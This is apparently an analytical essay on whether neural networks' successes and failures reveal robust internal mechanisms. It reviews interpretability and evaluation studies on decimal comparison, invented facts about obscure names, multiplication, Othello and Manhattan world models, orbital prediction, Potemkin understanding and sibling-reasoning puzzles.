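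In both layouts, the model got three pairs right, correctly ranking 8.7 above 8.12 and 7.9 above 7.85, for example. If it generally read decimals as verses or dates, it would have failed these comparisons too. The same objection applies to an explanation that Sandoval takes from Levy and Geva (2025), that models represent a number as a string of digits and not by its value. If Llama went wrong on 9.11 by comparing 11 with 8, it should also have compared 12 with 7 and ranked 8.12 above 8.7. Something about "9.11" in particular seems to matter, and its fame as a date is an obvious candidate, but the other pair the model got wrong was 10.9 and 10.11.

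Competing mechanisms remain the best explanation, though the evidence is only moderate. Two quite different interventions corrected the answer, but in one small model and on very few questions. Newer models may no longer make this error, but neither tracing study included a model that had stopped making it.

### Invented facts about half-familiar names

Language models sometimes make up facts, most often about obscure subjects. Lindsey and colleagues traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". This is reasonable for a text predictor, because a sport normally comes next and the name gives no clue as to which. When they asked the question in chat format, the model replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. They wanted to know what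 in the network prevents the guess.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that the chat format itself turns on, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name activates these features further. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and it answers "Basketball".

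The researchers tested this by forcing the features on and off in the original model. When they turned up the "known answer" features, the model assigned Batkin an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down, the model sometimes acted as if it could no longer answer the question about Jordan, beginning its response with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

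The circuit also explains a mistake that the model made without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known" features active for Jordan, while Batson's had activated none. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. When they turned them up for Batson, it invented one, and the effect grew with the strength of the intervention.

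The mechanism for declining therefore works, as the answers about Batkin and Batson show, but a familiar name can switch it off even when the model lacks the particular fact needed to answer. This happens most easily with names that are neither famous nor unknown.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found a similar switch with a different method. It identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to known and unknown people, places and other entities. Pushing the activity along these directions made the chat model refuse to answer questions about well-known entities, or invent facts about unknown ones. The researchers had found the directions in the base model, before its chatbot training, and conclude that this training repurposed an existing switch. The directions seem to work by interfering with attention heads in later layers, which normally carry facts about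 an entity to the place where the model answers.

Of the failures traced in a finished model, this one has the best causal evidence, because two teams changed the behaviour in both directions. But Lindsey and colleagues needed interventions that were very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Turning on the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, although one would expect it to be from their account. They infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

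No published work seems to have traced this error inside the leading models of 2026, but the behaviour persists. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, and the models treat them much like real but rare ones. Using nonexistent concepts makes errors easier to detect, because any substantive answer must be invented, whereas facts about rare concepts are hard to check in large numbers.

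### Multiplying long numbers

Multiplication is the clearest case of training failing to produce a mechanism. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer (two layers, with four attention heads each) on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It solved less than 1% of new problems correctly, while a network of the same size, trained on the same problems with a different method, solved all of them.

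The difficulty comes from how much information a digit in the middle of the answer depends on. Let $a_0$ be the last digit of the first number, $a_1$ the one before it, and so on, and likewise for $b$. To find digit $k$ of the answer, counting from the right and starting at 0, one adds the relevant products of single digits and the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the previous place:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

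The last digit of the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ is the answer's digit $c_k$, and the rest is the next carry. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the calculation goes as follows.

| Place $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of products | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Their sum | 5 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 23 | 15 | 40 | 0 |
| Running sum $\hat{c}_k$ | 5 | 16 | 19 | 49 | 27 | 17 | 41 | 4 |
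| Digit $c_k$ | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The last digit needs only one product, 1 × 5. The 9 in place 3 needs four products plus a carry that depends on six more. The network wrote its answers from right to left, as people do on paper, but the digits it had already written don't contain the carries. To continue correctly, it has to recover them from the original numbers.

During standard training, the network learned digit places 0, 1 and 7 of the product quickly and place 2 later, but it never learned places 3 to 6. Place 7, the leading digit, is probably easy because a rough estimate of the product is usually enough to determine it. About 81% of the network's individual digits were right, but almost none of its complete answers were. Neither training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 nor using a larger network with 12 layers made any difference.

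The successful network learned by implicit chain of thought. At first, its training examples included the written working, which for 12 × 34 would be 48, then 360, then the running sum 408. At each pass through the data, the researchers deleted a few more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and answer remained and the network had to do the working internally.

Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time in both networks and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the network with standard training, some early digits that should have affected the middle of the answer did not. Probes trained to read the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ were far more accurate in the successful network. In that network, each attention head in the first layer attended to a pair of digits, such as $a_1$ and $b_1$, and stored information about their product. Heads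 in the second layer then retrieved the products needed for the current digit of the answer. The successful network also represented the ten digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, much like the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in language models. The network with standard training had no such obvious pattern.

The researchers then tried to repair standard training without showing the network any written working. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded the second layer for making $\hat{c}_k$ readable:

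$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{running sum}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. The two-layer network now reached 99% accuracy, and its attention heads collected the digit pairs in a similar way to those of the successful network. This is strong evidence about the cause. The design could carry out the multiplication all along, and a change in the training signal was enough to produce the missing mechanism.

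The experiment does not show which part of the added signal made the network succeed. Bai and colleagues credit the reward for gathering information from distant digits, but the signal also gave the network the intermediate results. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication involves long-range dependencies. If one arranges the products of all digit pairs in a two-dimensional grid, every step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. In this view, the distances come from writing the digits in a single line, as a transformer receives them. The two papers agree that the standard transformer lacks the mechanism but differ on what keeps it from learning one.

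Some accounts of this work claim more than the experiments show. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, and that a model without a way to store intermediate results will keep failing however large it is. But the networks in the study were tiny and were trained only on multiplication. Bai and colleagues also cite an earlier model with two billion weights that levelled off at 95% accuracy, far above the small networks' 1%. They note that some commercial models do multiply such numbers correctly, perhaps with the help of tools. As with addition, the mechanism inside the network matters mainly when a model has to answer immediately.

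### Many factors at once

The difficulty of combining the products and carries behind a middle digit resembles a broader weakness that researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have measured. *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, 2026) describes their measure of difficulty, "relational complexity", which reflects how many things and relationships a solver must consider at once. A solver can compare two numbers at a time if each number in a puzzle is one more than its neighbour, but comparing pairs doesn't work if each number depends on five others.

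The researchers wrote tasks in mathematics, chemistry and biology with different levels of relational complexity. Some were versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out a grid's rule to complete it, with numbers instead of the usual shapes. Even the most advanced models they tested did much worse when many factors interacted than when few did, though they did well on the simpler tasks. The tasks were not especially long, and accuracy fell well before the input filled the models' context windows. Lukas Fesser, one of the study's first authors, says that the models fail "in a very predictable way".

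The prompt contains all the input, but the models may still lose some of it on the way to the answer, as may happen in letter counting. They may also never have learned to combine so many relationships, like the network that never learned the middle digits. Or they may combine them correctly and then give more weight to a simpler rule that fits part of the grid. John describes only tests of behaviour, and a drop in accuracy is compatible with all three explanations. Probes could narrow this down by showing whether the individual relationships, and their combination, are readable where the model answers. If the combination is readable there and the answer is still wrong, the next experiment would be to suppress the simpler rule. The Kempner researchers are exploring a different approach, training models on such tasks with reinforcement learning.

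## Does success show that a robust mechanism is present?

Right answers can be as hard to interpret as wrong ones. When a network does well on problems that were not in its training data, a natural explanation is that it has learned their underlying structure, because no list of memorised answers could cover so many cases. Researchers call this learned structure a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure, and takes success at the board game Othello as evidence that a network has one.

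A high score doesn't guarantee that a model has a robust mechanism. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But a robust mechanism, in the sense defined for arithmetic, also has to work on unfamiliar inputs and be used whenever a task calls for it. Inferring such a mechanism from the score means assuming that the model could not have earned the score without learning the true structure. Researchers can test this assumption in small artificial worlds, where they know the true structure exactly.

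### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of square names, such as A4. The network received no rules, no picture of the board and no indication that C4 lies below C3.

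On new Othello games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this. When the researchers trained a network without any games that used one particular opening move, out of the four possible, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong about more than 20% of squares in every layer. Slightly larger probes were wrong about only 1.7% in the best layer. On an untrained network, the larger probes were wrong about more than 25%, so the probes weren't simply computing the board from the list of moves.

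*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work very well after all when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the same internal signal can stand for black on one move and white on the next.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the internal activity $x$ until the probe reported a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square:

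$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit in successive layers because later layers also draw on earlier activity that still reflects the real board. The edits changed the network's predicted moves. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, got near-perfect results with simpler, linear edits, after which the network gave only moves legal on the edited board.

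This is about the best possible evidence that a network represents its world and acts on the representation, but it doesn't show how the network works out the board. A later analysis of the same network found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, quote one of them: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not depend on the colours of the discs, which determine whether anything flips. If B4 already belonged to the opponent, the move would flip nothing in that row, and other rules would have to outweigh this one. A person would instead apply one rule to every square and direction. The analysis did not rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm of this kind.

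Repeating similar local rules for different parts of the board may be close to the best this network can do, because it receives the 60 playable squares as unrelated tokens and has no built-in way to apply one operation everywhere. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared this network, which was trained on random games, with one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. Earlier tests had found little difference between the two. But when both networks were forced to make moves they had not chosen, the one trained on random games still played almost perfectly, whereas the one trained on championship games failed immediately. A large collection of narrow rules can apparently produce robust play if the training games are varied enough.

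### Valid routes and an impossible map

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues replaced the board with Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained three transformers on taxi trips, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The first transformer learned from shortest routes, the second from routes that were shortest after the length of each street was randomly changed to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks through the city.

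Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid on new pairs of starting point and destination. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A linear probe also identified the current intersection from the networks' activity more than 90% of the time. By the standards of the early Othello work, these networks had learned the map.

The paper gives an example of how such tests can mislead. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two positions can also allow the same next move and still differ many moves later.

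Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression score uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Whatever is legal after one route is legal after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. Their distinction score uses routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different situations. If $B$ is the set of shortest continuations that are legal only after $s_1$, and $L(s)$ is the set of continuations the network accepts after $s$, the recall is

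$$\frac{|B \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}.$$

The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. In another test, the researchers added detours by replacing some of the network's directions with randomly chosen legal ones. The right-hand columns show the share of valid trips for different probabilities of a detour at each step.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
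|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks. Trips in that training set averaged about 40 directions, so if the test trips were similar, only about a third of them would have included a detour. In that case, nearly all the trips with a detour must have failed.

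The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some streets labeled northwest ran east, and others would need flyovers. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, the researchers corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

The network with this impossible map was also the one that coped with detours. Even when the researchers replaced half of its directions, 97% of its trips were valid, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a network fragile. A single bad route can add a false street to the reconstructed map, whereas the detour test measures how often errors make a trip invalid.

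The compression score is also very strict, since a pair of routes scores zero if the network accepts even one continuation after one route but not after the other. Distinction recall has a different problem, because a network trained on shortest routes learns to give legal but inefficient turns a low probability, whatever its map is like. The detour results are better evidence of fragility because they don't depend on the 1% threshold.

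Failures can still come from bad planning rather than a bad map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the Manhattan experiment with test trips that required planning no further ahead than the training trips did, so that failures would more likely reflect the map. It also used 48 layers instead of 12 and found that depth helped substantially, while width made almost no difference. Too little depth may explain part of the weakness of the 12-layer network trained on shortest routes, but it can't explain the false streets of the random-walk network, which already had 48 layers.

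The random-walk network was also much larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had about 40 times as much training data. But the network trained with altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk network, had over a third as much data, and did worst of all under detours. Route variety therefore seems to matter more than size, as with the Othello games.

### Orbits without Newton's law

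A network can also predict well using a different mechanism from the one scientists would hope for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that repeated the last position.

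Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, which he described as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that applies to much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To find out whether the network had anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

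They then trained it on forces from a larger set of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and didn't depend on distance. A simple method that predicted each force from the most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities, led to the correct formula all five times.

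That comparison isn't entirely fair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, and the simulation left out the pull between planets, so the positions contain almost no information about the planet's mass, which the force formula needs. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the further training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, but the best-fitting formula was still wrong.

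The experiment is good evidence that the network did not have Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but weaker evidence that it lacked a robust mechanism for predicting orbits. The network was trained only to predict positions, and a network could do that for every orbit in this simulated world by fitting ellipses accurately, without representing force.

The paper's general method tests a network's inductive bias, or how it tends to generalise from very little data. For Othello, the researchers gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. If it generalised by board position, it would give the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained copy scored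 0.71 and 0.84.

Training on Othello had still taught the network something reusable about the board, though perhaps not the whole board in a form that later training could easily use. When the researchers trained both versions to judge which player had more discs, the one with Othello training was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other.

When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the full board, many of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had often recovered enough of the board to choose the next move. This resembles Tsiokos's result with small networks, in which information the objective did not require became harder to recover.

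### The same picture from two networks

Even a network that is correct on every possible input can be badly organised inside. Kumar and colleagues show this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

One of these networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and software bred variations of them, with no fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in a network with the same layers and trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

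Each neuron inside these networks also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display what each one computes as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the layers before the output are a patchwork in which the two sides don't match. Changing one weight of the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas every such change to the trained network distorts the picture meaninglessly.

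Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, in this case drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large language models, and that these representations harm generalisation, creativity and later learning.

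The two skulls prove that output alone can't establish a network's internal mechanism, but they don't show how common the problem is. The trained network had to draw only one skull, so representing symmetry gave it no advantage. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that had to draw trillions of different skulls might well learn symmetry. They also note that transformers differ from their simple networks in ways that could help or hurt.

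Their evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. Each comparison rests on three trials per prompt. GPT-4o may have failed with words because replacing only some of them makes the sentence ungrammatical, and models tend to avoid improbable text. If so, the failure is not evidence of separate mechanisms for replacing numbers and words.

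Kumar and colleagues argue that GPT-4 might still be fractured inside, with better coverage hiding the gaps. Because this is possible, better answers can't count as evidence against the hypothesis. Such evidence has to come from examining the model's internals. Feucht and colleagues examined how Llama-3.1-8B computes small sums and found an adding circuit that was shared across contexts, not fractured.

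### Explaining a concept and using it

The inference from success to understanding works better for people, and Mancoridis and colleagues offer an explanation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few well-chosen questions can expose it. Let $f$ be a person's interpretation of a concept, $f^*$ the correct one, and $F_h$ the set of all interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if

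$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^* \qquad \text{for every } f \in F_h,$$

and no smaller set would do. Models may hold interpretations outside $F_h$. If so, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still misinterpret the concept. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and equally often when asked to edit one. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly,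 completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

These results clearly show that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can apply a concept. It is less clear that the errors are as inhuman as the paper claims. The paper reports no human scores on the same tasks, only examples that people who understood the concept would supposedly get right. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but can't spot it in an online post. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and also required correct answers to some questions about using the concept. This made only a modest difference to whether a model then answered all ten further questions correctly. But that is a demanding standard, since a model that was right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

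They also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. This kind of inconsistency varied greatly even among models of that time, all of which are now old. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than GPT-4o but did worse at editing examples.

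### Larger models and good approximations

One objection to these experiments is that small networks trained on narrow data may be a poor guide to the largest models. A network trained only on shortest routes is unlikely to learn what happens after a wrong turn. Frontier models are trained on street directions, physics textbooks and much else, and the random-walk network shows how much variety can help. Later work on the Manhattan task doesn't answer this objection, because it has also used small networks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained one with 12 layers.

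Some of the same researchers also tested general-purpose models, though they had less control over what these models had learned. In the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about the seating of three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which tested whether it accepted the same further clues after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open. Vafa and colleagues later gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet with the force at 10 of 450 points, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. These models could surely state Newton's law, so the most likely problem is that they didn't identify it as relevant.

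Current models are stronger and better able to work out unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra's result on the games of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of a flexible ability than a high score on familiar exam questions would be. But the score alone doesn't show whether Astra builds one coherent model of each game or relies on many partial rules.

Another reply is that a model of the world doesn't have to be exact. Newton's law is an approximation, and engineers rely on it. The Othello network's local rules produce almost perfect play, and the random-walk network reaches its destination despite the false streets in its internal map. That performance is enough for many purposes, and it would be a mistake to insist on a tidy internal map.

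Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the conditions in which people use it, and ordinary test conditions may be easier. Drivers miss turns and roads close, so a taxi company considering the network trained on shortest routes should care more about its 69% trip completion rate with rare detours than its 99% rate without them.

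## Does failure show that a robust mechanism is absent?

The taxi networks' failures after detours invite an inference in the other direction, from wrong answers to a missing mechanism. An essay in The Yale Review reasons in roughly this way about AI in general. It points to bizarre errors, inconsistency and failures of generalisation, and concludes that if AI systems have internal models of the world at all, these are "not like ours". A stronger version of the inference can be written as an argument with two premises:

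1. A robust mechanism for a domain would succeed throughout that domain.
2. The model fails on some problems in the domain.
3. So the model has no robust mechanism for that domain.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it can mean two things. By the definition used for arithmetic, a model that computes the right result and then ignores it has no robust mechanism, because it doesn't use the result when the task requires it. People who make the inference usually also mean that nothing in the network can do the task in general, but the definition doesn't imply that. Of the four failures that researchers have traced inside networks, only long multiplication was a clear case of a mechanism that training had never produced.

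### A sound procedure with patchy knowledge

A robust mechanism can still fail when it lacks information it needs. Suppose someone has a perfect method for adding in columns but never learned 7 + 8. They will get about 4% of two-digit sums and nearly 20% of ten-digit sums wrong.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a mathematical version of this point. He places all possible tasks along a line, where each point $x$ has a correct answer, which is a number. The correct answers drift randomly along the line, so that neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. (Formally this is a Brownian motion, in which the average squared difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks.) The AI knows the correct answers only at scattered points. For any other task, it draws a straight line between the nearest known answers on either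 side. No other method would have a smaller expected squared error, which for a task between known points $a$ and $b$ is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}.$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In the middle of a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2. A single ideal procedure covers the whole line, but its results are still uneven.

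Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose planks sag more on longer spans. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the mean span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. A benchmark that tested every span once would make the bridge look safer than it feels to cross. Doubling the number of pylons halves all of these lengths but doesn't change their proportions.

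| | Spans | Mean span | Experienced span | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bridge | 2 m and 8 m | 5 m | 6.8 m | 1.36 |
| Twice as many pylons | 1 m and 4 m | 2.5 m | 3.4 m | 1.36 |

The same is true if the known points lie at random. A random task then falls, on average, in a gap twice as long as the average gap, however dense the points are. Denser knowledge reduces the error everywhere, but the error remains just as uneven relative to its average.

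Gans thinks this helps to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. I think it explains less, because people usually count an answer as a failure when its error exceeds a fixed size. Someone who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres can safely cross the second bridge. With random gaps that average 2 metres, about 20% of tasks fall in gaps longer than 6 metres, but when the average shrinks to 1 metre, fewer than 2% do. So failures by a fixed standard can nearly disappear even if relative unevenness stays the same.

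Gans built the model to study when people should adopt an AI tool, and it is not evidence about how networks work. It does prove that a system can follow a single sound procedure and still perform unevenly. But it can't explain every failure. An ideal predictor could calculate $\sigma^2$ and report which of its answers are uncertain, so confident wrong answers are evidence against a system being an ideal predictor. Gaps in knowledge are also a poor explanation for failure when the question supplies every fact needed to solve it.

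### Where the domain ends

Whether a model has failed inside a domain depends on where the domain ends, and people tend to group problems that look alike to them. When Llama-3.1-8B named the wrong month, for example, its addition circuit had usually added correctly, even though the errors looked like failures of addition.

This reply is empty if researchers can redraw the boundary after every failure, since even a lookup table works perfectly on the problems it contains. They need to set the boundary independently of the failures, for example from a circuit they have found or a prediction they made before the test.

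Tasks with several steps cause a related difficulty, since a model can fail one because of a step that has little to do with the ability under test. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, measured how often this happens. The researchers, most of them at Google, divided ten tasks about images and videos into 46 smaller ones and recorded which depended on which. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and several versions of Gemini, attempted the dependent steps under three conditions: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt, and with incorrect answers to them. If $A$ is a model's accuracy without help and $A^+$ its accuracy with correct earlier answers, the share of its errors that correct earlier answers remove is

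$$\frac{A^+ - A}{1 - A}.$$

| Type of task | Accuracy without help | With correct earlier answers | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

Without help, the models did worst on cognitive tasks, such as planning an action. When given the correct answers to earlier steps, they did better on these tasks than on spatial or temporal ones. If we ranked the models' abilities by their unaided scores, we would mistake errors from earlier steps for failures of reasoning.

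One earlier step often accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Supplying the single most helpful answer gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them. The step it answered was rarely the one that the models found hardest on its own. In one example, supplying one answer raised accuracy on the whole task from 27% to 65%, although the model was weakest at a different step. A list of a model's weakest skills is therefore a poor guide to why it fails at a larger task.

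Incorrect earlier answers also helped on cognitive tasks, where 10 of the 12 models did better with false information than with none. In long chains of planned actions, false answers eventually helped about as much as true ones. Part of the improvement probably came from seeing the task laid out in steps, whatever the steps contained. This still weakens the inference from failure to the absence of a mechanism, because the models could do more than their unaided scores suggested. But it also means that one can't attribute the whole 54% to mistakes in earlier steps.

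The remaining errors are also ambiguous, because a task may have prerequisites that Hu and colleagues didn't list. What they call "intrinsic capability", accuracy when earlier answers are correct, may therefore still reflect failures on those prerequisites. The persistent spatial errors make it more likely that a spatial mechanism is missing, but they don't establish it.

### Alice's brother

Failure is much better evidence that a robust mechanism is absent when a model solves one version of a problem but fails another with the same structure. Both versions need the same knowledge and steps, so any sensible definition of the domain would include both or neither.

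In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built such a test from one question. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is one of his sisters. The researchers made four versions by changing only the numbers, none of them above 7, and asked each version at least 30 times.

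GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. GPT-4o averaged 59% across the versions, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, while most other models of that generation averaged well below 40%. Asking the models to think carefully changed the averages but not the large differences between versions.

The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had almost always failed the original question did well on these, whatever numbers were used. They could evidently read the numbers, handle family relations, add, and count Alice as a girl.

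Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise the structure that the versions share. This is convincing as a judgement about reliability, since a general solution would not depend on which small numbers the question contains. But the control questions make it less likely that the models lacked the necessary parts. The control question about the total number of girls even has the same answer as the original question, $M + 1$. The models seem to fail at a narrower step, perhaps counting Alice among her brother's sisters or using that count in the answer. When the better models answered correctly, their written reasoning was usually correct too. The paper describes this reasoning as fragile and hard to access robustly, which is a weaker claim than that it is absent.

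Reasoning models did better, but their scores still varied. On a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings, with an extra statement to remove ambiguity, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%, compared with 80% on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest for strong high school students. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 73% on the contest problems and 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview varied much less and averaged above 70% over three versions of the problem.

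Those better results may come partly from familiarity with the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the original question became public and answered it almost perfectly, but did badly on a similar question that was not yet public. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on the original question, it showed the same pattern. A month is a short time for a question to get into a model's training data, so familiarity is only a possible explanation for Claude's results.

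The test's problems are not very diverse, an obvious weakness that Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. Large swings on a few closely related questions show that something is wrong with how models answer those questions, but not how common such swings are across elementary reasoning.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

A broader test of the same kind gives weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from a well-known set of primary school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions from each, with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with an added detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

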